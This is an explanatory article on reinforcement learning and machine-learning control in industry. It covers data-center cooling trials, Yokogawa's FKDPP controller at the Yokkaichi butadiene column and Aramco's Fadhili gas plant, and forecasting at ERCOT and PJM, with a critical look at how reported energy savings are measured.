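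The software had about a minute to choose its settings. Even with only four possible values for each continuous setting, there are some 10 million combinations, which the action constraints cut to around 100,000 for the networks to score. The plant had two modes, ordinary cooling with compressors and "free cooling" with cold outdoor air. The software always produced all 12 values, and those that did not apply to the current mode were not used.

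In one case of sensor drift, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F in the main pipe, exactly at the limit. This saved energy and was the right decision if the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the same setting would have kept the water at the wrong temperature without registering a violation. The learned correction also becomes wrong as soon as a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor.

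To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and the old rules for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch, grouped the other hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers within each group. They then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the amount of time it covered. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The old rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for the trial.

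Both trials ran during the transition between warm and cool weather, and savings were larger when it was cool and the load was light. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves fewer choices to optimize. A trial in high summer might therefore have shown smaller savings. On Google's server floor, however, the advantage was greatest under heavy load, so there is no general rule about when learned cooling control helps most. Rawat accepts the trials as genuine reinforcement learning on commercial cooling but counts them as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

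### Training in a simulator

Meta wanted to avoid experimenting on live data centers. Most of its existing data centers take in outside air, filter it, mist it when the weather is hot or dry, and blow it down to the servers with a wall of fans. Separate control loops set targets for the air's temperature, humidity and flow. The learned controller adjusts only the airflow target, which determines how fast the fans run. The older software calculated that target from a few inputs, such as server power and the temperature of the cold aisle, where servers draw in air. Meta says this simple logic was hard to make accurate because conditions in different parts of the building affect one another.

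Meta (2022) described the simulator two years before it described the controller. Engineers enter the building's geometry, construction materials, cooling equipment and control logic. The simulator then solves heat-balance equations to calculate how the building responds to weather, server load and setpoints over time. These equations still apply in conditions missing from past records, unlike a model fitted only to those records. Detailed airflow simulations can also handle new conditions, but they run far too slowly for training by trial and error.

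Meta tested the simulator on a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature at one data center fell to −2 °F (−19 °C). The simulator started from the conditions at midnight on February 7 and, for the next 15 days, received only the outdoor conditions, two setpoints and the server load. Its predictions of the supply air temperature were off by 0.5 °F (0.3 °C) on average. On 24 randomly chosen dates from the same year, the average error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

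The storm was a limited test of the simulator's supply-air predictions, because a control loop held the supply air near its setpoint throughout and the simulator had both the setpoint and the loop's logic. The command for mixing hot and cold air was harder to predict because it moved between 15% and 100%. Meta says the simulator followed it accurately but gives no error figure. Neither test measured errors in predicted fan energy or cold-aisle temperature, which the airflow controller has to balance.

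Training begins from a state that Meta's sensors recorded. The software tries different airflow setpoints in the simulator, which returns the next state and a reward for each. It keeps the best pairs of state and action and trains the policy on them. The aim is to use less energy and water while limiting how much the air warms in the cold aisle, or keeping the pressure there higher than in the hot aisle so that exhaust air does not leak back. The simulator can also simulate weather that a site has not yet had, or a new building that has no records.

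In 2021 Meta began a pilot in one data-center region, with the policy setting the airflow directly. Meta reports that, on average, supply fans there used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water. The 20% covers only those fans, not all cooling. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so cutting the airflow by about 7% would be enough to save that much energy (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). Water use falls because there is less air to mist on hot or dry days.

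Meta shows one week of the policy's setpoint alongside the original one, and notes that airflow savings convert easily into fan energy. It does not mention switching between controllers, so it probably calculated the savings from the gap between the two setpoints. This method has the advantage of comparing them in identical weather. But the old software uses the cold-aisle temperature, which the learned controller changes, so it might have chosen somewhat different setpoints if it had been in full control.

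Meta says temperatures stayed within specification, and in 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing data centers. It has not published the trial's design or said what takes over if the policy fails.

### Learning from old logs

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained their controller on operating logs, without a simulator or experiments on the plant. The logs came from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China that host a large video-sharing site. They covered about 20 months for Room A and 15 for Room B, and the air-cooling units ran under PID control throughout. This controller controlled the equipment more directly than the other two, sending a fan speed and a valve opening to each unit every five minutes, up to 22 commands in all.

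Offline RL learns from a fixed set of records. Training estimates the long-run value of each action, *Q*, and the recorded results can correct that estimate only if the logs contain the action. Suppose the fans in the logs always ran at 70% to 80% and the estimate for 40% is much too high. Nothing in the logs will correct it, and a policy that selects the action with the highest estimated value will choose 40%. This risk applied here because staff had seldom changed the PID setpoints, so the recorded fan speeds and valve openings covered only a narrow range.

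In simplified form, Zhan and colleagues train the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

The first term favors actions with a high estimated value. The second penalizes the policy's action more the further it is from *a*, the logged action for that state. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising λ lets the policy move further from the logs, and the team found that doing so within a reasonable range could save more energy.

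The third term tests whether the team's model of the room is self-consistent. One part of the model predicts the change from the present state to the next, and another predicts the change from the next state back to the present one. The two predictions should be negatives of each other. If the first is that an aisle will warm by 0.4 °C and the second is a change of only −0.1 °C, the mismatch suggests that the model has not learned what the action does. The real calculation applies the same test to a compressed version of the sensor readings. The model also includes a map of which sensors are near each other and which are near each cooling unit, so it doesn't have to learn the layout from limited data.

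The team penalized unfamiliar actions rather than forbidding them, because a policy restricted to actions in the logs could do little more than imitate the PID controllers. The consistency test can miss errors, since the forward and backward predictions can agree and both be wrong. On a small test rig, though, removing the test clearly worsened energy efficiency at both server loads the team tried.

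The policy also handles temperature through a penalty that rises smoothly as a cold-aisle sensor approaches and passes its limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough in some conditions. The data center's operator was cautious and let them control only four units in each room at first, then six, then all of them. The experiments ran for more than 2,000 hours between January and December 2024, and the team reports no violation of the 25 °C limit in the cold aisles. For part of that time, PID controllers still ran most of the units and could have compensated for a mistake by the policy.

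| Units under learned control | Saving in Room A | Saving in Room B | Length of the runs behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% | Three daytime runs of 6.5 to 7.5 hours |
| 6 | 16% | 16% | Six days |
| All (11 in Room A, 10 in Room B) | 21% | 20% | 24 hours in Room A, 55 hours in Room B |

The two highest figures each come from a single run. Their baseline is 14 daytime hours of PID operation in May, while the runs with all units took place in late October and November. The team chose periods with similar server loads. The season probably does not explain the whole gain, because the units' energy use fell when the learned controller took over in the autumn, while the server load and incoming water temperature stayed steady. In a longer comparison in Room B, the learned controller ran four units for 14 days in June and PID ran them for the next 14. The learned controller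 was more efficient at every server load, and its advantage grew as the load rose.

The savings also cover less than the paper's summary suggests. Zhan and colleagues measured only the air-cooling units' electricity, as a share of the servers' electricity, and left out the chillers and cooling towers. In Room A this share fell from about 4.4% to 3.4%, a saving of roughly 5 kW in a room whose servers draw more than 550 kW. But the paper describes 14% to 21% savings in the data center's cooling system and says that cooling typically takes 30% to 40% of a data center's energy, from which a reader could infer a cut of perhaps 7% in the whole building's energy use. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* repeats the 14–21% figure without saying that it covers only the air-cooling units.

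The team does not report the chillers' electricity use. This matters because the policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the cold-water valves slightly wider, which could have made the chilled-water system use more electricity. A large increase is unlikely, since the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the water hardly changed.

The team compared its method with rival methods on the rig, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the production rooms were too valuable for such tests. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads, under a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two rival learned controllers kept energy use low but let the cold aisle get too warm. The team's own method stayed within the limit and, by the team's account, was the most efficient at all three loads, ahead of PID and the MPC method of Lazic and colleagues.

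Global Data Solutions supported the production experiments and helped fund the work, and some of its staff are co-authors. Zhan and colleagues also use their project page to recruit for a startup that the Tsinghua team is building.

### What the savings are compared with

The three methods cannot be ranked by these percentages, because each set covers a different part of the cooling system and uses a different kind of old control as its baseline.

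| Trial | Old control | Energy counted | How the two were compared | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Hand-written rules, tuned before the trial | Chiller plant | Alternate days, matched by weather and load | 9% and 13% |
| Meta | Original airflow calculation | Supply fans | New setpoint against the original one | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | PID control with rarely changed setpoints | Air-cooling units, relative to server energy | Separate periods with similar server load | 14–21% |

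The measured saving depends on how well the old control worked. Suppose a neglected plant uses 100 units of energy. An engineer retunes its rules and cuts this to 85, and a learned controller then cuts it to 76.5. The learned controller's saving is 10% when compared with the tuned rules and 23.5% when compared with the neglected plant, though most of the larger figure came from the engineer's work. So the 9% and 13% savings at the chiller plants could be a greater achievement than the savings of about 20% in the other two trials.

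The reported savings from better rules alone are as large as those that the learned controllers achieved. Guideline 36, from the American heating and cooling engineers' society ASHRAE, is a published set of control sequences for commercial buildings that involves no learning. Zhou, in *The State of ASHRAE Guideline 36*, cites savings of 11% to 35% of whole-building electricity in field demonstrations in California. Lu and Chen (2024), in *Energy Saving Estimation of ASHRAE Guideline 36 Supervisory Setpoint Reset Controls*, estimate that improved setpoint rules save up to 20% of energy in the cooling season. Neither source covers data centers, and the 20% figure is a best case.

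Comparing a learned controller only with the existing control can't show whether the saving required machine learning, so the controller also needs to be tested against good conventional control. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* describes how researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran separate field tests of conventional control, Guideline 36 and reinforcement learning (RL) in one test building. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) covers a similar test in an occupied house, comparing RL with MPC and a constant setpoint. An owner who only wants to know how much the energy bill will fall can reasonably compare with the existing control alone.

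The way a trial measures its savings can also inflate them. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling in real buildings. They judged that 71% used test methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. In one such method, researchers simulate the old controller instead of running it. The building model's error is often as large as the 10% to 20% saving they are trying to detect. They can also adjust the model in ways that make the old controller look worse, perhaps without noticing the bias.

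Tests that controlled only part of a commercial building reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that heat moves between the controlled rooms and their neighbors, so that part of the saving is offset by higher energy use in the neighboring rooms. Energy use may similarly have shifted to the chillers in the Chinese trial, which were not counted, and to the fans inside the buildings that the Google and Trane plants cooled, because the learned controller's reward did not include the fans' energy.

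Tests of less than a week also tended to show larger savings. A building's walls and floors store heat and cold, so a new controller can use less energy during a test by drawing on what was stored before it took over and leaving less at the end. Khabbazi and colleagues say that this effect can last for a few days. The two-hour gap after each handover at the chiller plants looks short by comparison, although a controller that makes cold water has less opportunity to use this stored energy than one that sets room temperatures.

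After excluding tests with these weaknesses, Khabbazi and colleagues found that energy savings in commercial buildings averaged 15%, with longer tests weighted more heavily. The savings of 9% and 13% are a little below this average for advanced building control, much of which uses MPC rather than RL. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings, and none of the three cooling trials did.

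Ullah and colleagues propose that every study state what the old controller was, which equipment the energy figure covers and where the test took place. It would also be useful to report costs, since only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave the cost of installing and maintaining the controller or discussed the difficulties involved. At the two chiller plants, setting up and running the controller included tuning the old rules, cleaning the sensor data and negotiating 83 constraints with the people who ran the sites.

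## Chemical and gas plants run by reinforcement learning

Poor control of the equipment in the cooling trials usually leads to warm air and a higher energy bill. Chemical and gas plants hold flammable or toxic material, so poor control there can be dangerous as well as spoil the product. At least two such plants now run partly under reinforcement learning (RL), one with a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, and the other with a gas-treatment unit at Fadhili, Saudi Arabia. Both use an algorithm from Yokogawa, a Japanese company that also supplies the distributed control system (DCS) at each site. Nearly all the evidence comes from Yokogawa or its customers.

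### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business, which became ENEOS Materials. The distillation column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Heat at the bottom of the column boils the mixture, the more volatile substances rise, and the others run down as liquid. Because the boiling points are close, a clean separation takes a lot of heat and steady conditions.

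Waste heat supplies part of the heat at Yokkaichi, and steam supplies the rest. The operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible but had to keep the liquid level in the column steady, because fluctuations could lower the purity. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account that Yokogawa sponsored, they did this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the outdoor temperature.

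The staff had already tried to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), model-based software such as MPC that supplies setpoints to PID loops. They say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that neither attempt worked, but they don't explain why, so it is hard to tell whether a better MPC design would have succeeded. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked well, so it looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work. The learned controller took over work that people had been doing, unlike those in the cooling trials, which competed with existing automation.

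### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of a method for training robots with many moving parts. Ordinary RL may need a vast number of trials, and each of the three components in FKDPP's name reduces the data or computation needed for learning.

Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy moves after each round of learning. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, explain that it measures the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In simplified form, the update is

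$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,b)}}$$

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, *Q* is the estimated long-run value of that action, and η sets the size of the change. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open a valve a little or close it a little, and a few noisy trials suggest that opening is better by one unit. A policy that simply took the best estimate would now always open the valve. With η at 1, the probability of opening rises only to 73%. It reaches 88% if the next trials agree, and returns to 50% if they suggest the opposite by the same amount. An early mistake therefore does less damage, and the software wastes fewer trials recovering from it.

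The kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. The software estimates the value of an action in a new state from its value in similar recorded states, so it can use what it learned at a liquid level of 30% when choosing an action at 31%, and it doesn't need to visit every combination of readings. Comparing each new state with every stored one becomes slow as records accumulate. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used an approximation called Fast-food to keep this calculation fast enough, and named their variant FFDPP.

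"Factorial" refers to the actions. If each of two valves has five possible movements, there are 25 combinations. A factored policy handles each valve's choice separately, which leaves 10 options to evaluate. Dave's *Vinyl Acetate Process Model* describes an academic model of a chemical plant with 26 variables to manipulate. With five options each, these would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ combinations, compared with 130 separate options. However, a factored policy may miss movements that are only good in combination, such as opening one valve as another closes.

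Zhu and colleagues tested their variant on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The learned policy was stable, raised production and performed about as well as a leading model-based controller. It had no access to the simulator's equations, although someone still had to build the simulator. According to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), RL also has the advantage of doing most of its computation beforehand, while MPC's repeated optimization can take too long for a large and uncertain process.

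### Thirty trials on three water tanks

Takami and colleagues ran the robot method, without the factorial part, on three real water tanks that Yokogawa uses to train control engineers. Water enters the top tank through a valve and drains through the middle tank into the lowest one. The task is to keep the lowest tank 30% full, which is difficult by hand because its water level takes time to respond to the valve.

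The software could change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points every two seconds. Its reward at each step was 0.1 × (30 − |*L* − 30|), where *L* is the level in percent, which gives 3 at the 30% target and 0 when the tank is empty. Each trial began with the lowest tank empty and lasted 200 steps, after which the software updated its policy. Thirty trials took about four hours. The team repeated the 30 trials ten times for each of two versions, which differed in how often the software read the sensors.

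| Controller | Readings per decision | Time to settle near the target | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | — | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| RL | 1 | Did not settle reliably | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| RL | 4 | 82 seconds | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

Four readings in a row show whether the water is rising or falling, which probably explains why that version did so much better. It learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30%. But it held the water more than a percentage point too high on average, while PID, which has an integral term, was almost exactly on target. The PID controller was fairly easy to beat on speed because the team tuned it with a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot. When Yokogawa (2023) put FKDPP on sale, it reported a later furnace test in which the learned controller settled in about 10 minutes and an automatically tuned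 PID controller in about 30.

The thirty trials contained 6,000 decisions. At one decision every 15 minutes, the pace at which the Yokkaichi operators worked, they would take about nine weeks on the real column, and the early decisions would be poor. These figures also leave out the work of getting the algorithm to learn at all. According to *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later study of simulated vinyl acetate production, much of the time needed to set up reinforcement learning goes into adjusting the algorithm's parameters by trial and error.

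### From simulator to closed loop

The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers used the plant's design information to build a model of the column in a plant simulator, where FKDPP learned its policy (Yokogawa, 2022). A simulator can include faults that rarely occur in the plant. The vinyl acetate simulator in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) offers 36 malfunction scenarios, including heavy rain and failed pumps. Yokogawa gives no such list for Yokkaichi and has not published the reward, the sensor inputs or the simulator's error.

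That last omission matters because a policy can perform worse in the plant than in the simulator, as happened in the Darmstadt heating network. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan said that FKDPP does not depend too heavily on an accurate simulator. Gradual policy updates may help the software learn from few trials, but they cannot correct a simulator that models the column incorrectly.

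In the second stage, an engineering review, the team ran the policy on past operating data to check whether its commands were stable and how it responded to problems. If engineers could not explain its behavior, or the energy benefit was unclear, the policy went back for more training. This kind of replay can reveal strange commands but not how the column would have responded to them.

For the next six months, the software proposed valve settings from live data, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). The team checked process stability, product quality and whether experienced operators were satisfied with the instructions. Sakura said that the long review lowered the risk and helped operators understand and trust the software.

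This stage tested the policy on the real column while operators could still stop bad commands. But it tested only the commands they accepted, so if they rejected an unusual setting, nobody learned whether it would have worked, and the next state the software received resulted from the operator's choice. In closed loop, each command changes the readings the software uses to choose the next one, so small errors can compound. Six months of good recommendations are therefore strong evidence about single decisions but weaker evidence about long sequences of them.

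The software got direct control only after this. It changed the valve settings themselves, which Yokogawa calls the manipulated variables, so it had the highest of the four degrees of authority. Gopalakrishnan says a whole project usually takes one to two years, depending on the process, with training a small part of that.

### The trial and the years since

The closed-loop trial ran from January 17 to February 21, 2022, a total of 840 hours. According to Sakura, nobody took over manually and the column made no product outside its quality limits. At their usual pace, operators would have made roughly 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yokogawa announced the result as the first time AI had directly controlled a chemical plant, based on its own survey of other projects.

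The trial was long enough to show that the controller was stable in winter conditions, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If off-spec incidents occur at random, 35 days without one are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 12 days. Yokogawa does not report how often the column went off-spec under manual control, so the controller's record cannot be compared with the operators'.

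After a maintenance shutdown, the software resumed control in April 2022 and ran for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept the level stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C between seasons and the feedstock's composition changed daily. Staff said the control range was within 5% of the target level, and they hoped to narrow it to about 2%. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023.

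Yokogawa also considers it a sign of robustness that the same model could stay in use after staff modified the plant during routine maintenance. This is hard to reconcile with its own case study, in which a new version of the model, with better stability, started up after the April 2022 shutdown. Both accounts could be true if the plant had a second shutdown later that year, or if the old model could have continued but the team chose to improve it. If the team chose to improve it, the year-round results provide little evidence of how the original model handled the modified plant.

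The best-known figure is a 40% reduction in steam use. The baseline is the steam the column used to maintain its liquid level under manual control, not the whole plant's steam. The matching 40% cut in carbon dioxide covers only emissions from that steam. Gopalakrishnan says the customer calculated and approved the figure. Neither company has published the tons of steam, the dates of the comparison or any correction for the weather, the feed rate or the supply of waste heat. If neighboring equipment produced more waste heat while the AI was in control, the column would have needed less steam under any controller.

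A large saving is still plausible, because an operator with other duties has to leave a margin for whatever happens in the next 15 minutes, and the staff point out that a person cannot operate both valves at once. The software did better than manual control, but it was not tested against a newly designed MPC controller.

By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of operation, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. This is better evidence of reliability than the 35-day trial, and it is unusual in a field where many tests last days. The same confidence calculation would put the rate of such problems below about one every 16 months. However, this evidence relies on a customer's statement at the vendor's conference and on what ENEOS Materials counts as a model-related problem.

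### What remained active around the software

Sakura's rule was that the AI model should never be the only safety barrier. Fixed rules limited the commands the model could issue, and the DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, as did the plant's other safety systems. Yokogawa describes the site's control system as linked to emergency shutdown devices and to fire and gas protection, and the staff say the plant has safety instrumentation. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned, and operators could stop it at any time.

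When the learned controllers at the Google and Trane chiller plants handed back control, tested automatic rules took over. At Yokkaichi, returning to "normal DCS operation" means that a person adjusts the two valves again, because conventional automation had not worked. After four years of routine AI control, some operators may have had little practice at adjusting the valves, and they would probably have to resume during a disturbance, when the task is hardest.

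One member of the production team recalls several phone calls during the trial from operators asking whether they could turn the software off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. The column stayed within specification, and operators later became comfortable with the unusual movements and learned from them. Some operators had asked permission when they already had the authority to turn the software off, which could cause delay in a real emergency.

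Like Google, the companies have not published the limits or how often the software reached them, so it is unclear how much the limits contributed to the record of good product.

### Several agents at Fadhili

The Yokkaichi software controls two valves on a single column. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger project with the oil company Aramco at the Fadhili gas plant, where several FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gas. Each agent is a separately trained policy that controls part of the process.

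Natural gas can contain hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous and corrosive, and carbon dioxide. Plants usually remove them by sending the gas up through a column against a flow of amine solution, which absorbs both. The used amine goes to a second column, where steam heats it and drives off the absorbed gases. Pumps then return the cleaned amine to the first column. Circulating less amine saves steam and pumping power, but if the flow falls too far, the treated gas will contain too much hydrogen sulfide.

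Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, assessed them and connected them to the existing distributed control system to use the plant's safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the agents controlled the core process. In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, while the process was more stable and needed far less manual intervention. Yokogawa said the detailed evaluation was still under way.

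Neither company gives a baseline or test period for these figures, and "amine use" could mean either the amount in circulation or the amount the plant has to replace. If it means circulation, the amine and steam figures may largely reflect the same saving, since the second column needs heat roughly in proportion to the amine passing through it. A 10% cut in a unit this size could still be worth more than a 40% cut on one column.

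Using several agents makes learning harder because each one changes the conditions that the others face. Suppose one agent sets the amine flow and another sets the steam. The flow agent learns that it can circulate less amine because the amine arrives very clean. The steam agent learns that it can clean the amine less thoroughly because plenty of it is flowing. Either change would be safe alone, but together they could let hydrogen sulfide through. A shared reward helps because it penalizes both agents for bad gas, but it doesn't show whose action caused the problem. The agents can also get stuck correcting for each other's last move.

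Introducing the agents in phases makes such problems easier to trace. Engineers can add one agent while leaving the others unchanged, and if the process becomes unstable, they can check the new agent first. But the earlier agents may not have been trained to work with the new one. The same problem arises when an operator switches one agent off and the rest have to work with a person. Three agents can be on or off in eight combinations, and a thorough test would cover all of them.

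Yokogawa has not said how many agents there are, what each one controls or how they coordinate. Gas Processing News calls them "coordinated", while Gopalakrishnan says at one point that they complement each other and at another that they work independently. If engineers designed separate policies to avoid interfering with each other, that would be a more modest achievement than agents learning to cooperate, though separate policies might be easier to check.

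### A standard function in CENTUM

Both plants use CENTUM, Yokogawa's DCS. Yokogawa announced a new version with AI functions as standard, on sale from November 19, 2026, in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The title describes the release as supporting "AI control" and including "AI estimation". Before this version, FKDPP was separate software that plants connected to the DCS through a standard data interface.

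Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives more detail, although software wrote the article and the site published it without human review. It reports that the learned controller runs as a block inside the field control station, the same hardware that runs ordinary loops, and that operators monitor it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop. AI estimation, which calculates a quality such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, runs on a separate station. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, according to the article.

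The platform for running a learned controller is now standard, but each plant still needs its own simulator, training and assessment, which take most of the effort in a project like the one at Yokkaichi. The number of systems already installed is therefore a poor guide to how many plants will soon use AI control, and many of those systems are older versions.

Moving the controller into the control station removes the risk of a broken connection between the AI software and the DCS, but a hardware fault could then disable the learned controller and the ordinary loops together. Yokogawa protects against this by running its safety instrumented system on a separate safety control station. If a plant uses both new functions, controlling a column with one learned model and estimating product quality with another, a bad temperature sensor could distort both models' outputs. The estimated quality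 would then look fine while the real product went off-spec, and laboratory samples would catch the error only later.

Displaying a learned policy in the same kind of box as a PID block will make adoption easier, but it could also make the policy seem more predictable than it is. An engineer can judge roughly how a PID block will respond from its three tuning numbers, while a policy learned in a simulator has no equally simple summary.

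### A lighter role for the software

AI can also help with this kind of separation without controlling any valves. Evonik Oxeno uses a system called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its uses include producing 1-butene, which, like butadiene, has to be separated from hydrocarbons with similar properties. Evonik explained in November 2026 that engineers had checked a physical simulation against operating data and used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios. They then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second.

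COMPAS reads current process data and recommends an efficient operating point on a dashboard, but the operators make the final decision. Evonik does not describe it as reinforcement learning. In its first applications, COMPAS reduced steam use per unit of product by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The company hopes for long-term savings of 9% to 18%.

The savings of 6% at Evonik Oxeno and 40% at Yokkaichi have different baselines, so the gap between them does not measure the value of giving software direct control. Yokkaichi's column, where people had adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, may also have had more energy to save. FKDPP can also work in an advisory role. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes a brewery trial in which it produced a temperature schedule for fermenting beer. The brewmaster reviewed the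 schedule and set the temperatures by hand, and fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

The better reason for direct control at Yokkaichi is the number of decisions. A brewer can review one schedule for a whole batch, and a good operating point for a 1-butene column may last for hours. On the butadiene column, an operator would have had to review and enter nearly 100 pairs of valve settings a day. That was acceptable for a six-month test, but doing it permanently would have left operators with much of the work the project was supposed to remove.

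## Machine-learning forecasts in power-grid dispatch

Power-grid operators use machine learning mostly for forecasting. The forecasts feed the programs that schedule power plants, but do not control equipment themselves. If a forecast underestimates the next evening's demand, too few generators may be running that evening, and some of the others take many hours to start. Two American operators, ERCOT and PJM Interconnection, have described their forecasts in some detail. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, and PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

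### From a forecast to a running generator

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect automatically. Operators therefore plan around the *net load*, which is demand minus wind and solar output. The generators they can turn up and down have to supply this remainder.

Unit commitment decides, hours or days ahead, which generators to start. Dispatch then sets the output of the running generators every few minutes. In simplified form, the dispatch program chooses each generator's output *p<sub>i</sub>* to

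$$\min \sum_i c_i\,p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = \hat D-\hat W-\hat S,\qquad \sum_i \left(p_i^{\max}-p_i\right)\ \ge\ R$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the generator's cost per megawatt-hour, the terms with hats are the forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, and *R* is the reserve, the spare capacity that covers errors and breakdowns. A real program also keeps the flow on each power line within its limit. Every plant then gets a target output, and its own control system moves the valves, much as a PID loop follows a setpoint.

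PJM uses an hourly forecast that looks seven days ahead to commit generators and to decide whether a plant or line may shut down for maintenance (PJM, 2023). A second forecast covers the next six hours in five-minute steps and goes mainly to the dispatch program. It starts from the latest measured demand and gradually merges with the hourly forecast. An error in the hourly models therefore has little effect on the forecast for the next few minutes. It has much more effect on the forecast for later hours, but there is still time to correct it before they arrive.

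Wrong inputs can still reach the dispatch program unnoticed. ERCOT found that most price anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, which includes more than forecasts, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT used hand-written rules to look for such errors and, as of August 2025, was developing a machine-learning tool to find them faster.

### The demand forecasts in daily use

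ERCOT forecasts demand for each hour of the next seven days and for each five minutes of the next two hours. Its in-house models combine neural networks with linear regression, according to *Board Education*, a briefing for ERCOT's directors (Woodfin and Billo, 2024). The inputs are weather at 49 stations, the day of the week and holidays. ERCOT runs the same model on four sets of weather forecasts. Two runs each use one weather forecast for the whole state. The third uses the most extreme available forecast for each zone for the following day, and the fourth does the same for days four and later. ERCOT also averages the four resulting demand forecasts with two from its control-room software.

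PJM has eight forecasting models. Four are neural networks, two search for past days with similar weather, and two are blends. Some suit particular conditions, such as a sudden change in the weather. PJM calls the hourly forecast one of its first applications of machine learning, so this is an established use.

Much of the error comes from the weather forecast. On the hottest days, PJM's demand changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit (0.6 °C), which is more than the typical error of the demand forecast. PJM averages the forecasts of three weather companies, giving more weight to those that have done well. In 2024, ERCOT used forecasts from three companies and four global weather models, and had contracted for more. Woodfin and Billo name the four global models, and none is an AI weather model, which learns from past weather instead of solving equations for the atmosphere. An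 operator could add an AI model as another input and use its output in the same way.

ERCOT runs a "backcast" to separate weather-forecast error from demand-model error. It feeds the actual weather into the current demand models, so any remaining error comes from the models.

ERCOT gets its wind and solar forecasts from two vendors and pays for the wind forecasts according to their accuracy. Mago reports in *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* that average errors in 2020 were 4.28% a day ahead and 2.36% an hour ahead for wind, and 5.84% and 4.80% for solar. The inputs include wind speed, turbine locations and the temperatures at which the turbines can operate, but Mago does not specify how much the vendors rely on machine learning.

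### A better model, and where it failed

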